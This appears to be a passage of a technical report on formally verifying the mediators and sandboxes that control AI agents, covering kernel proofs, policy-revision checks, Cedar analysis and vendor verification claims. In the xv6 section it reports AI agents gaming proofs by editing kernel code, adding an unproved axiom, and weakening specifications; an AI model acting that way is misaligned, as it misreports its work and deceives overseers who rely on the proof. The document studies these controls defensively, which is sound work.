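1. assume that the function's argument fits the type, so the stored length is some n,
2. work out that the loop counter stays between 0 and n − 1, so each write lands inside a buffer of n characters,
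3. follow the pointer to the next message, which has the same n and is never null.

The analysis raises no alarm for the function, but at each call it checks that the argument fits the type. Once it has verified every function, the whole program is spatially safe. The analysis of ASTERIOS had to follow the kernel's whole cycle. This one can check functions one at a time, so developers can use it before a program is complete.

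Simonnet and colleagues tested the analyser on the executable code of the message library and of 16 functions from the Lisp runtime of the text editor Emacs. On the library, the analyser raised 18 alarms with the extracted prototypes and none after 83 lines were edited by hand, and the analysis took 1.28 seconds. The Emacs functions for lists and buffers ended with no alarms, and those for strings ended with four. Simonnet and colleagues identified none of these four as a real fault. Emacs runs Lisp programs much as the Python interpreter runs Python programs, so these results show that the method can handle parts of an interpreter, though not the programs it runs.

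The types do not record when a program frees memory, so the analysis cannot rule out *use-after-free*, where a program keeps using memory that now holds something else. The analysis therefore suits programs that allocate all their memory in advance, such as many small kernels, and programs with a garbage collector.

For a mediator that allocates nothing after start-up, a complete proof of this kind would come close to proving that an attacker cannot take it over. This is because the types amount to a non-trivial invariant about the mediator's process memory, which an attacker's code running inside that process could break. The analysis would still have to cover all the code in the process, including the language runtime.

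### An estimate for a mediator of 8,000 instructions

Suppose a company has a native mediator that compiles to 8,000 instructions, a little less than ASTERIOS. Nicole and colleagues needed 58 hand-written lines for about 10,000 instructions. At the same ratio, the mediator would need

8,000 × 58 / 10,000 ≈ 46 lines.

An engineer who knew the code could probably write that much in a few days. But the answer depends heavily on which program supplies the ratio:

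| Program | Lines by hand | Size | Lines for a mediator of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTERIOS, full count | 58 | 10,000 | 46 |
| ASTERIOS, count in the 2020 preprint | 58 | 2,542 | 183 |
| Emacs functions | 73 | 615 | 950 |
| Message library | 83 | 401 | 1,656 |

The last two rows are less reliable than they look. Simonnet and colleagues measure size in "commands", which may not be machine instructions. Their lines also describe kinds of data, and a program twice as long does not usually have twice as many kinds. Most of their effort went into understanding someone else's data structures, which a mediator's own developers would already understand. Even so, 46 looks like the optimistic end of a range that extends into the hundreds.

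A mediator also differs from a kernel in ways that adding more lines may not fix. If it allocates and frees memory for each request, the types cannot rule out use-after-free. The developers would have to reserve fixed buffers at the start, as in the mail core, or allocate memory from pools that each hold one kind of object, as EducRTOS does.

Text is another difficulty, because a mediator has to examine individual characters to find the end of an address or the folders in a path, whereas kernels mostly handle numbers and tables. The four alarms remaining in the Emacs string functions, which have only 109 commands, are a small sign of this difficulty. Memory safety also isn't enough for paths, because a function can wrongly treat /work/../home/passwords as inside /work without accessing memory outside its buffers.

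The policy is the largest addition. The analyser has no general way to state a rule such as "every recipient is on the allowlist".

Developers could make the policy easier to prove by changing the mediator's interface. For example, a request could give each recipient as a position in the allowlist, such as "number 2", and the core could copy the address from the list. The core could then send only to people on the list, provided that the position is within the list and nothing alters the list. The first condition is ordinary spatial memory safety. The types can also require that a counter never exceeds 50, because the analyser raises an alarm when a program stores a value that breaks the type of its location. But the counter's type doesn't establish the order of events, so somebody would have to prove another way that the core increments the counter before every send.

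### Proving the source and checking the compiler's output

The seL4 project proved its policy-like properties first and dealt with the compiler later. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of the kernel and proved that the C code refines it, in the same sense that PocketFlow's implementation refines its abstract system. Anthropic puts the total effort at 20 person-years in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

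The extension to machine code uses *translation validation*. Proving a whole compiler correct is a very large job, so the method checks only what the compiler produced for this one program. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein do this for each function:

1. They translate the C code into a graph of simple operations.
2. They translate the machine code into a graph of the same kind, using a formal description of the ARM processor.
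3. Automatic solvers try to prove that both graphs produce the same result from the same input.

For a function with GCC's multiplication trick, for instance, a solver would have to prove that the shift and multiplication give the same result as dividing by 360 whenever the input is a multiple of 360. If the solver fails, either the compiler made a mistake or the solver was too weak to find the proof.

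The check was almost fully automatic. It covered the roughly 9,500 lines of C verified in the earlier proof, compiled by an unmodified GCC with modest optimization. The properties proved of the C code therefore hold for its machine code, without assuming that GCC or the linker is correct. Like the source proof, the check left out assembly routines and direct hardware access. Kaashoek and Zeldovich add that the verified seL4 runs on one core, handles interrupts only at a few points, and excludes devices that write to memory on their own.

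Most of these exclusions would matter less for a mediator. The mail core is an ordinary process, which leaves page tables, interrupts and devices to the operating system. Its code could be plain C, except for the few instructions that make system calls. Most of the effort lies in the source proof, because translation validation only carries down to the executable what people have already proved about the source. Translation validation also needs a precise mathematical meaning for the source language and a compiler whose output can be matched to the source function by function. A program compiled from Dafny to Python has no native functions to match, and it can't run without the interpreter.

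### A proof that begins with the bytes of a kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich reason directly about the executable instead of the source code. They ran the ordinary build of xv6 and proved a theorem about a computer that starts with the resulting kernel file's bytes in memory. AI agents wrote the proof using Claude Code, and Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked it.

The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Its length is between those of EducRTOS and ASTERIOS, and close to that of the imaginary mediator. It does far more than either of those kernels, with a file system, pipes, and up to eight cores that can all run kernel code at once. It also accepts interrupts while running its own code, which the 2021 version of BINSEC/CODEX could not handle. The October 2026 revision of the paper reports about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and 102 days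 of work, including the time to build the framework.

By the theorem, the kernel maintains its invariants in every execution of a detailed model of the machine. The model uses RISC-V International's adopted formal description of RISC-V processors for each core, to which Kaashoek and Zeldovich added memory, devices and power failures. The invariants imply that user programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory and can re-enter the kernel only through its own entry point. This rules out privilege escalation, as Nicole and colleagues define it, for xv6 on this model.

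With many cores, the difficulty is that anything may change between two instructions. The proof deals with this by treating memory as something that a piece of code can own. The statement *a* ↦ *v* means that address *a* holds the value *v* and that nothing else may read or write it meanwhile. A lock at address *l* can look after some property P of the data it protects:

there is a value v such that *l* ↦ v, and either v = 0 and the lock owns P, or v = 1.

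Here 0 means the lock is free. Code that acquires the lock receives P, may break it temporarily, and must restore it before releasing the lock.

A mediator would need this to handle several calls at once. In the example of the single email to Alice, P could be "*left* is 0 or 1, and *tried* plus *left* equals 1". A call would take the lock, test *left*, change both numbers and release the lock. The proof of those steps can ignore all other calls, because none of them can access the numbers while the lock is held. A general theorem then extends the result to every possible interleaving.

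The project found 11 faults in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program *grep*. It also exposed an error in the processor description and one in its translation to Lean. At least two of the kernel faults were in its dealings with the hardware, where a proof about C code would probably have missed them:

- RISC-V processors may keep old instructions in a cache after the memory behind them has changed. When xv6 loaded a new program into reused memory, the processor could execute leftovers of an earlier program. The kernel now clears the cache before it returns to a user program.
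- The kernel relied on the processor to record which memory pages a program had used, but never switched this feature on. It worked in the emulator QEMU, the only place where anyone had tested xv6, because QEMU turns the feature on by default.

An analysis of machine code also misses the first of these if its processor model has no such cache. A proof from the executable can therefore cover very different amounts of the hardware, depending on the model.

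The theorem does not establish *liveness*, meaning that something eventually happens, so a kernel that stopped responding would satisfy it. The kernel still halts deliberately if it runs out of certain internal records. The theorem also does not rule out one process learning another's data. The trusted base includes Rocq, the machine model, and a Python script that copies the kernel file into Rocq, but not GCC or the linker.

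### Any program in user mode

To show that user programs can't harm the kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to cover programs that nobody has written yet. They describe a state of the machine in which

- the processor runs at user privilege, with anything at all in the program counter and the general registers,
- the program's memory can also hold anything, but none of it belongs to the kernel,
- every exception or interrupt leads to the kernel's handler.

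They prove that if the machine is in such a state, and the handler is safe to run, then the machine can continue safely forever. The proof goes cycle by cycle, showing that any instruction the processor fetches either leaves the machine in a state that still fits the description or enters the kernel's handler.

This is the empowered transition again. In BINSEC/CODEX, a few trusted lines of the analyser describe the effect of arbitrary user code, whereas for xv6 that description is a theorem about the processor model, with a proof of about 41,000 lines that Rocq has checked. A wrong assumption about user code would have stopped the proof. This happened with the first version of the description, which required the core to be awake, although RISC-V has an instruction with which a user program can put the core to sleep. Sleeping is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to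 the kernel, but the description had to allow for it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved what particular programs do on this kernel. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers the machine code of the kernel, the shell that reads the command, and *echo* itself, but its conclusion is only about the characters that leave the machine.

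An out-of-policy effect also concerns what leaves the machine, so this is the closest existing model for a full proof about a mediator. The corresponding statement for the mail core would be that every message sent over the network connection goes to Alice or Bob. Proving that would require a model of the network device, but the machine in the existing proof has only serial ports and a disk.

### A sandbox for unknown programs

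The same work contains a proved sandbox. A command called *seccomp*, after a similar Linux feature, runs any program with certain system calls blocked, and every program that it starts inherits the block:

| What the confined program tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Open, create, link or delete a file | Blocked |
| Kill another process | Blocked |
| Start another program | Allowed, under the same restrictions |
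| Read or write through a handle that it inherited | Allowed |
| Print to the console | Allowed |

The theorem implies that the unknown program cannot alter any file except through inherited handles. The program can still write to the console, so it can convincingly imitate the shell's prompt. The theorem therefore places no constraint on the console's output until the machine restarts, after which the output is again fully specified.

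An agent's shell needs this kind of guarantee because the policy can't list every program the agent might write. The sandbox theorem holds regardless of the program, so we only need to check which handles a script receives, a much smaller problem than predicting what it will do. The runc failure came from a mistake about which handles were passed on.

A mediator could apply the theorem by opening each approved file itself and passing only the resulting handle to the confined program. The handle would be a capability in Hardy's sense and would also protect against time-of-check faults.

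The guarantee still falls some way short of what a practical agent sandbox needs. A coding agent creates files all the time, and each new one would need the mediator's help. The theorem doesn't cover network connections, because the model has no network. It shows that files are protected from changes, but not that the confined program can't discover secrets, for example by observing how other processes behave. An agent could steal an API key without changing any files if it could read the key and find a way to send it out.

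### Automation and AI labour

The xv6 and ASTERIOS proofs are automatic in different senses. For ASTERIOS, BINSEC/CODEX follows a fixed procedure that an engineer can rerun in minutes without knowing how it works. The xv6 proof came from a long collaboration in which two experts decided what the agents would write.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts totaling about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as an instruction to finish one function's proof. In the long ones, they told the agents which abstraction to use or rejected one the agents had proposed. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, often several at a time. These figures are somewhat low because about 9% of the session records are missing. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

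The agents were good at proofs once somebody had stated clearly what to prove, but poor at choosing the concepts. In the file system, they wrote specifications about individual bytes on the disk, and these specifications grew until the agents could no longer finish the proofs. They could finish them after the researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file record and a directory. Deciding which code owns which data, the central question for concurrent programs, also took human effort.

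Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to the goal. On the theorem about user programs, one agent began writing statements about every instruction and every memory content a program might have. The researchers eventually stopped it, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. That theorem, the kernel's page tables and the recovery of files after a crash each took three attempts. The researchers say they hadn't fully understood these problems when they first assigned them.

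Reviews by other agents helped in some of these cases. After one agent had worked on the disk cache for about two days without making progress, two more reviewed the cache's design. The three exchanged the design document about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

An agent couldn't prove the correctness of a function that reserves a record for a new file. The function was unprovable because another part of the kernel released such records too early. On one attempt the agent changed the kernel's code so that the proof would succeed, and on another it added the missing fact as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers noticed the code change because the agent couldn't save it to the official xv6 code, and the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom. A project to verify a mediator would need the same two precautions,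 since a proof that relies on altered code or an invented axiom doesn't show that the original code is correct.

*Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* argued for full automation in 2020 because proof assistants demanded so much work. AI agents that write proofs have weakened that argument, since even a million lines of proof are no longer a reason to give up when no person has to write or read them. Agents can also prove properties that the automatic analysis can't express, such as what a program prints. But when the automatic analysis applies, it has the practical advantage of ending with either a proof or a list of alarms, whereas an agent can work for days and produce neither.

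For a mediator, an automatic analysis could check every build for memory errors and takeover, while agents prove the policy for the small part of the code that decides which actions to allow. Such a project could start from the xv6 framework, since about 265,000 of its lines are not specific to xv6. However, most of those lines concern RISC-V processors, and agent runtimes usually run on x86 or ARM.

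### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's October 2026 report describes applying the same labour to more software, in less depth. With its partner Theorem, the company had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to repair faults in some of the libraries before the proofs could succeed.

One proof, for a RISC-V library, shows that single-threaded test programs built from it never crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. This is much weaker than the xv6 theorem, which covers a whole multicore kernel. But a mediator consists partly of ordinary libraries, and the mail core's proof left out two of the harder ones, for JSON and encryption. If such libraries came with proofs, less of the surrounding code would have to be taken on trust.

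The limit on input size would be a serious weakness in a general parser, because an attacker could send a longer input. It would matter less in the mail core, which rejects any request with more than ten recipients or an overlong subject or body. If the proof's limit is at least as large as the longest request the core accepts, the proof covers every request that can reach the library.

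## Keeping the guarantee valid as code and policies change

A proof from the executable applies only to the bytes of one file, and the next release replaces that file. Agent runtimes get new releases very often. Claude Code reached version 2.1.114 on April 18, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 2.1.335 on December 3. The version number rose by 221 in those 229 days, though Anthropic may have skipped some numbers. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an unofficial tally, lists 22 releases in the four weeks to April 29, an average of one every 31 hours, with about 26 changes each.

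OpenAI updates Codex less often. It went from version 0.106.0 on February 26 (*Codex CLI*, 2026) to 0.169.1 on November 18 (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The middle number rose about once every four days, not counting smaller fixes and previews.

Some releases change the permission checks themselves. Claude Code 2.1.232 changed the checks on certain shell commands, including commands that read their input from a file. The next version reversed this, with a narrower change to follow later, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233*. In early June, Anthropic (2026) also changed the mode that accepts edits automatically so that it asks before writing files that can run code.

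Here is how long it takes to repeat a proof after a change, for programs discussed earlier:

| Method | Program | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny's check of a finished proof | PocketFlow's dispatch loop | Seconds per path |
| Flux's check of Rust source | TickTock | About 3 minutes |
| Automatic analysis of the executable | ASTERIOS | About 7 minutes |
| Repair by an AI agent of a proof about the executable | xv6 | 35 minutes (median), 12.2 hours (longest) |

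All of these fit into 31 hours, but the programs are small, and the times don't include designing a proof for a new feature.

The comparison is much more favorable for a separate core, like the one for mail, because developers need a new proof only when the core changes or the sandbox permits more than before. Releasing a new version of the Python runtime around the core doesn't require one. Nobody has measured how often the core would change, but checks on shell commands probably change more often than a lookup in an email allowlist.

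### Running the analysis again

BINSEC/CODEX computes the invariant afresh from each executable, so there is no old proof to repair. The hand-written annotations describe the program's data and contain no instruction addresses, so the 96 builds of EducRTOS needed no new annotations when the compiler or its settings changed.

A new data structure may need new lines, though, and any change can cause a new alarm. Somebody then has to find out whether the alarm is real. The analysis may take seven minutes and the investigation several days, so a company that plans its releases around the analysis time alone will sometimes miss a date. It can still release on time by shipping the rest of the runtime with the previous core.

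### Repairing a proof about machine code

The xv6 proof is more fragile because it refers to particular instructions, and almost any edit to the source changes the whole executable. Suppose a call at address 1000 goes to a function at address 1400. A RISC-V call instruction stores the distance to its target, here 400. If an edit elsewhere makes the compiler insert a four-byte instruction between the call and the function, the function moves to 1404 and the distance becomes 404. The call instruction changes even though nobody edited that line of C, and every proof step that relied on the old address or distance fails.

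Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of the source 26 times in 102 days, about as often as Codex releases a new minor version. They report that an agent repaired the proofs within several hours after each change. Among the 25 updates with records, the median took 35 minutes and two prompts from a person, and the quickest took two minutes. The longest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the C code changed the specification and most of the kernel's addresses moved. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' working time on the project.

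The agents had built tools to make these repairs cheap:

- Proofs refer to functions and data by name wherever possible, and look up the address in the executable's symbol table.
- A script reads the new executable and regenerates the files that describe each function's instructions.
- Another script replaces outdated distances throughout the proofs, so an agent doesn't have to work through each broken step.

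Kaashoek and Zeldovich also built a tool that saves the proof checker's progress through a long file. After an edit, the checker processes only the part of the file that follows the edit.

The project's file layout also helped. Each function has separate files for its specification, its instructions, its proof, and the link between that proof and the proofs of the functions it calls. When these were all in one file, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier. Separate files make it clear what an agent may edit, and they let the computer check many proofs at once.

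A complete check takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Even with a complete check added to the median repair time, an update takes about two hours. An agent later ported the whole development to Lean, where the proofs check about five times as fast.

Most of the 26 updates were mechanical, but changing what the proof has to establish was slower. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich strengthened the system call specifications for their theorem about *echo*, each attempt took about an hour, and the problems emerged one at a time. They also found that agents were much better at writing new proofs than at reorganizing old ones. A mediator release that adds a new kind of permission would be more like this work than like a routine update.

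The description of the hardware can also change. The project updated its processor model three times, and the updates took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of agent time. The equivalent for a mediator is the description of the operating system's calls, and somebody would have to review that description when the system is upgraded.

### A build that stops unproved releases

A build pipeline is the series of automatic steps that turns source code into a release. To keep a proof valid, it could work like this:

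1. Build the executable and record its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents.
2. Run the analysis on that file, or regenerate the description of its instructions and check every proof.
3. Stop if there is an alarm, a failed proof or an axiom that nobody has approved.
4. Stop if the specification has changed, until a person has reviewed the change.
5. Compare the sandbox configuration and the list of routes with what the proof assumes.
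6. Release only a file with the recorded hash.

The third step, listing the axioms behind the main theorem, takes 17 of the 81 minutes for xv6. The fourth step prevents an agent from weakening the claim while repairing a proof. The last step matters because a second build from the same source can produce a different file.

Some projects already have such gates. AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar, its policy language, unless the mathematical model, the proofs and the tests that compare the model with the implementation are up to date. In Nucleus, an open-source agent runtime written in Rust, the automatic build fails if a change breaks a proved invariant. The project's documentation lists about 277 Lean theorems and 113 checks with Kani, a tool that explores a Rust program's behavior up to a fixed limit. They apply to a core of 10,000 to 15,000 lines, surrounded by about 70,000 more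 lines of ordinary Rust.

Part of the Lean model of Nucleus is written by hand, and the random tests that would compare it with the Rust code are only planned. Some changes to the Rust code could therefore leave a theorem true of the model but no longer applicable to the product. The project also has a goal that the number of proofs should never fall, but this is a weak safeguard because two trivial theorems could replace an important one.

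According to Anthropic's notes for early June, organizations that manage Claude Code centrally can restrict it to an approved range of versions. If proofs existed, a customer could stay on the last proved release, but it would not get the security fixes in newer releases until one of those was proved.

### When a wider permission blocks a task

Changing a policy requires no new code, so a build gate will not detect the change. The new policy can still break the system in surprising ways, as Shivakumar and colleagues show with an example from Agenra.

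An agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy is an ordered list of two single-use permissions, with the one for deleting B listed before the one for deleting A. For each call, the mediator uses the first permission that matches and has uses left.

An administrator now widens the first permission to cover either object:

| Calls | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
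| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then B | Both succeed | A uses the first permission, and the mediator rejects B |
| A, then A | The mediator rejects the second call | Both succeed |

The wider policy blocks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one. Ordinary tests can easily miss this because the mediator still accepts deleting either A or B as the first call, and a test that deletes B and then A still passes.

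Better bookkeeping would not fully solve the problem. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each allows one deletion. The agent first deletes A. If the mediator counts this against the first permission, the agent can't delete B next, and if it counts it against the second, the agent can't delete C. Without knowing the next call or being able to reassign earlier deletions, the mediator has no rule that allows both A then B and A then C. Shivakumar and colleagues take this result from earlier work on licenses for digital media and have checked it in Lean.

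### Two questions about every revision

Agenra treats *safety* and *client preservation* as separate questions. A policy is safe if it excludes every forbidden effect. A revision preserves clients if every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed is still allowed, given the same results from the tools. If Adm(P) is the set of sequences that policy P allows, the second condition is

Adm(P_old) ⊆ Adm(P_new).

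Shivakumar and colleagues tested revisions of the deletion policy against six workflows that had to keep working:

| Revision | Workflows kept | Forbidden sequence possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the first permission to A or B | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Add a second permission for A | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | No |
| Swap the two original permissions | 6 of 6 | No |

Listing all sequences is impossible if they can have any length, so Agenra looks for a *simulation* between the old and new ledgers. A ledger here is the list of permissions together with counters of how often the agent has used each one. A simulation is a relation between old and new counters that satisfies two conditions:

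- The starting counters are related.
- Whenever two sets of counters are related and the old ledger can charge a call, the new ledger can charge the same call, and the resulting counters are related again.

By induction, the new policy allows every sequence that the old one did. These conditions require the new policy to match every step of the old one, much as R1 and R2 in the PocketFlow proof required the safe abstract system to match every step of the program.

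The widened policy fails when A is deleted and then B. Both sets of counters start at (0, 0). Deleting A changes the old counters to (0, 1) and the new ones to (1, 0). The old policy then allows B to be deleted under its first permission. The new policy does not, because its first permission is used up and its second doesn't cover B, so no simulation exists.

A simulation always exists for a revision that only raises a quota, adds permissions at the end of the list, or swaps two adjacent permissions when no single call could match both. A Python program breaks a revision into such steps if it can, and otherwise proposes a relation between the counters. Lean checks the proposal, so an error in the Python program can't produce a false certificate. The certificate covers every possible email body because no permission depends on that field.

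In a test with 51 revisions, Agenra certified all 21 that kept clients working and none of the other 30. It certified 16 by breaking them into steps and five by using a proposed relation. For each of the other 30, the researchers replayed a workflow that the revision had broken. In separate measurements, median check times ranged from 70 to 142 milliseconds, fast enough to run the check whenever an administrator saves a policy.

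These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote the 51 revisions themselves, and 24 of them are the possible orders of one list of four permissions. Agenra also certified a real change, in which the developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised a free-message limit from five to ten. Dyad's code gives the quota back when a message fails and resets it after a time, while Agenra does neither, so the result applies only to successful messages within one period.

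Agenra's certificate proves that a change preserves workflows of any length, but not that the change is safe. In the task of emailing the report to Alice, raising the number of directory lookups from one to two preserves every workflow and lets the agent check the address again. Raising the number of sends also preserves every workflow, but Alice can now get the report twice. To find such problems, Agenra runs the mediator's own decision functions on every sequence of events up to a chosen length. This took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight, because the number of cases grew from 66,575 to over 12 million. The search can therefore rule out forbidden effects only in short workflows.

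The proofs apply to the compiled Lean core that runs in the deployed system. The core keeps the counters, labels and approvals, and makes each decision. Python translates the policy for the core, carries messages and starts the tools. An error in the Python code could make the system run a different call from the one the core approved. The certificates also assume that each task starts fresh, so they don't cover a task if an administrator replaces its policy halfway through. The simplest solution is to let running tasks finish under the old policy.

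### Policy analysis in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells automated policy analysis as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools that blocks every call unless a policy written in Cedar allows it. AWS states that the gateway checks all traffic passing through it against the policy, so the policy doesn't apply to any tool the agent can reach another way.

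Cedar allows a request if at least one *permit* policy applies and no *forbid* policy does. The order of the policies doesn't matter and no permission is used up, so widening a permit can't block a request the way it did in Agenra. The tradeoff is that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can't enforce "send once" unless other software keeps the count and supplies it with each request.

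Without memory, the analysis is much simpler. It translates the policies into a formula about an unknown request and uses a solver to search for a request with some unwanted property. If the solver proves that none exists, the result holds for every possible request. The analysis can also compare two versions of the policies by searching for a request that the new version allows and the old one doesn't.

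In AWS's example, an agent may give a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, which loosens the policy even though the edit looks stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount. The analysis classifies the new version as "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds, but a person still has to decide whether the change was intended.

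AgentCore runs the analysis when people write policies and when they attach them to a gateway. It looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other, and a finding normally makes the operation fail. AWS offers a setting that ignores all findings, so a customer who relies on the analysis should check that nobody has turned it on.

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved in Lean that five such analyses are correct. They determine whether policies

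- deny every request,
- allow every request,
- allow everything that another set of policies allows,
- allow exactly the same requests as another set,
- have no allowed request in common with another set.

The proofs show that if an analysis reports that a property holds, no valid request violates it, and if it reports a counterexample, the counterexample is genuine. Both guarantees assume that the solver is correct. The common framework took 158 hours to model and 505 hours to prove. With the framework in place, the five analyses and their proofs took one working day.

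Customers don't run this Lean code, however. Developers at AWS rewrote the analyses in Rust for a production service and compare the two versions every day on random inputs. AWS treats the engine that makes Cedar's decisions in the same way. For agents that rely on Cedar, the evidence looks like this:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lean model of Cedar's decisions | Proof |
| Lean versions of the five analyses | Proof, if the solver is correct |
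| Rust code in production | Random tests against the Lean versions |
| AgentCore's gateway and its translation of tool descriptions | AWS describes no proof |

Millions of random tests a day are strong evidence that common mistakes are absent. But an attacker looks for the rare input on which the two versions differ, and random tests may never include it. AWS also doesn't say whether AgentCore uses the same Rust service that Torlak describes.

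When Cedar itself changes, its proofs have to change too. Extending Torlak's framework took a few minutes for one new feature, four days for another, and eight days for dates and times, which is about twice the interval between Codex's minor releases. Editing a policy requires no new proofs because the theorems already cover every well-formed policy.

### Approvals, tools and skills during a session

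The same idea covers many changes that happen while an agent is working. Instead of proving that a mediator enforces one policy, we can prove that

for every policy p in a given language, no run under p has an effect that p forbids.

A new address on an allowlist then needs no new proof, because the mediator reads the list as data. Similarly, for the kernel, Nicole and colleagues proved one result for all user images that fit the declared types, then checked each image in seconds. Agenra also has a theorem of this kind, which states that confidential data stays out of public messages. It applies only to policies that meet certain conditions, which software has to check for each policy.

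User approvals fit this pattern if each one has a precise meaning. In Agenra, a reviewer can approve a single call, such as sending a particular summary to Alice. The approval specifies the operation, the stored values and the exact arguments. It no longer matches if the agent edits the summary, or even if the agent produces an identical one again, because the new copy is a different stored value. The mediator marks the approval as used before starting the tool. An approval can't override the other rules, so the raw report stays blocked.

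Shivakumar and colleagues proved that each approval leads to at most one call, and that this call is the one the reviewer approved. The theorem holds for every possible approval, but it doesn't show that the approval was wise.

Another approach is to let permissions only shrink during a session. Nucleus is designed to have a policy that "can only stay the same or tighten" while the agent runs. But it isn't always obvious what counts as tightening. Undoing the change in the deletion example narrows the first permission but makes the sequence "A, then B" possible again.

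The developers of Nucleus found a similar effect in their runtime through a counterexample in a proof, not through tests. The runtime requires approval for risky operations if an agent has access to private data, untrusted content and some way of sending data out. A profile for writing code has no web access, so the agent can run shell commands without approval. If someone adds web access, the same commands need approval. Adding a permission can therefore reduce what the agent can do without approval.

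New tools are harder because they bring new code. In AgentCore, a new tool starts out blocked unless an existing policy is broad enough to include it. The service must translate each tool's description into a list of operations and arguments before the analysis can check the policies against it. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the current policies would always block.

A skill is a package of instructions for the model, often with scripts. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each skill carry signed evidence that its scripts do only what its declaration lists. The runtime checks this evidence again at start-up, so it doesn't have to trust the skill's author. An automatic analysis computes a superset of each script's effects, such as "reads files" or "connects to this host". This analysis can't cover the skill's instructions, because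 their effect depends on the model, so the runtime checks every tool call that results from them.

Script analysis is the weaker half of the proposal. Metere assumes that existing tools can compute a script's possible effects in mainstream languages. But a script that downloads or builds another program could do almost anything, and a sound analysis would have to reject it. A sandbox avoids the problem, since one proof about the sandbox covers every script, including those the agent writes. A skill then needs a separate check only if it requires more access than the sandbox allows.

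Taken together, the changes divide like this:

| Change | What one proof can cover | What needs a check each time |
|---|---|---|
| New address or quota | The mediator enforces any policy it loads | Whether the policy is right and existing tasks still work |
| Approval of one call | The call runs at most once, as approved | The reviewer's judgement |
| New tool in its own process | The mediator blocks it until a policy allows it | The tool's declared effects and the policies that apply to it |
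| New skill with scripts | The sandbox confines any script | Any additional access |
| New plug-in inside the mediator's process | Nothing | The whole proof |

A tool's declared effects deserve the most suspicion, because the mediator has no other information about what the tool does. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that deletes several objects at once, but declared fewer deletions than it performs. The mediator checked the declared deletions correctly, but the tool also carried out another that was never checked against the policy. The same mismatch could arise without any change on the agent's side if the operator of a remote tool updates it without updating its description.

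## Checking whether a claimed proof shows what it says

A vendor could call an agent runtime "formally verified" because it has proved that the executable it ships satisfies a policy, or because it has checked a simplified model of one component. To find out which, a buyer needs the theorem, a list of its assumptions, and the files for rerunning the checks. The buyer doesn't have to read the proof, since a computer can check it.

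### The program behind the theorem

A theorem can be about an executable, its source code or a separate model. *Formal verification (security models)*, from the agent framework OpenClaw, describes models written in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. A program checks each security claim over a finite set of states. Many claims also have a deliberately faulty model, for which the program produces a counterexample. The document states that this does not yet prove the TypeScript implementation correct. If a programmer deleted a permission check from the TypeScript, the models would stay the same and every security claim would still pass.

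*CONTINUITY* (2026), a paper on combining security controls for agents, stays closer to the code. Its theorem holds under seven conditions, and the Python software enforces each of them. One condition is that every effect goes through a component that requires a permit, and a test adds a second path to show what happens when this condition fails. But nobody has proved that the Python code matches the formal model, so the evidence for the code consists of tests.

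A single project can contain both kinds of proof. In Agenra, some of the Lean proofs are about the checking functions that run in the deployed core and others are about companion models, so a buyer has to ask which kind each theorem is. The buyer also has to check the code around the verified core. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that mediation fails if an agent framework logs the core's rejection and then runs the tool anyway.

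### The cases a theorem covers

The PocketFlow theorem covers every sequence of typed actions, while other results hold only up to some size or number of steps. Such a limit is harmless if the runtime rejects anything beyond it.

Exceptions are easier to miss. The xv6 theorem about console output covers a list of commands that the user might type. If the user instead types a command that overwrites the shell program, the theorem no longer restricts what the system prints, although the kernel's invariants still hold. This exception is reasonable for xv6, but in a theorem about a mediator, an exception such as "unless the policy has changed since start-up" could exclude most real use.

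To find the exceptions, a reviewer has to read the definitions behind the theorem, which Rocq can list. For the console theorem of Kaashoek and Zeldovich, these definitions come to 4,627 lines, of which 1,591 state the conclusion and almost all the rest describe the machine. The official RISC-V model adds 21,212 lines. Together they make up less than 2% of the project. The reviewer can skip the specifications of individual kernel functions, because Rocq would reject the final theorem if they did not fit together.

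### Theorems that demand too little

A proof that a mediator never sends a forbidden email doesn't show that it sends permitted ones, because a mediator that refuses every call would also satisfy the theorem. The xv6 theorem has the same weakness, since it would allow a system that prints nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that starting xv6 in an emulator and typing "echo hello world" can rule this out. The equivalent test for a mediator is to request a permitted email and see whether it arrives.

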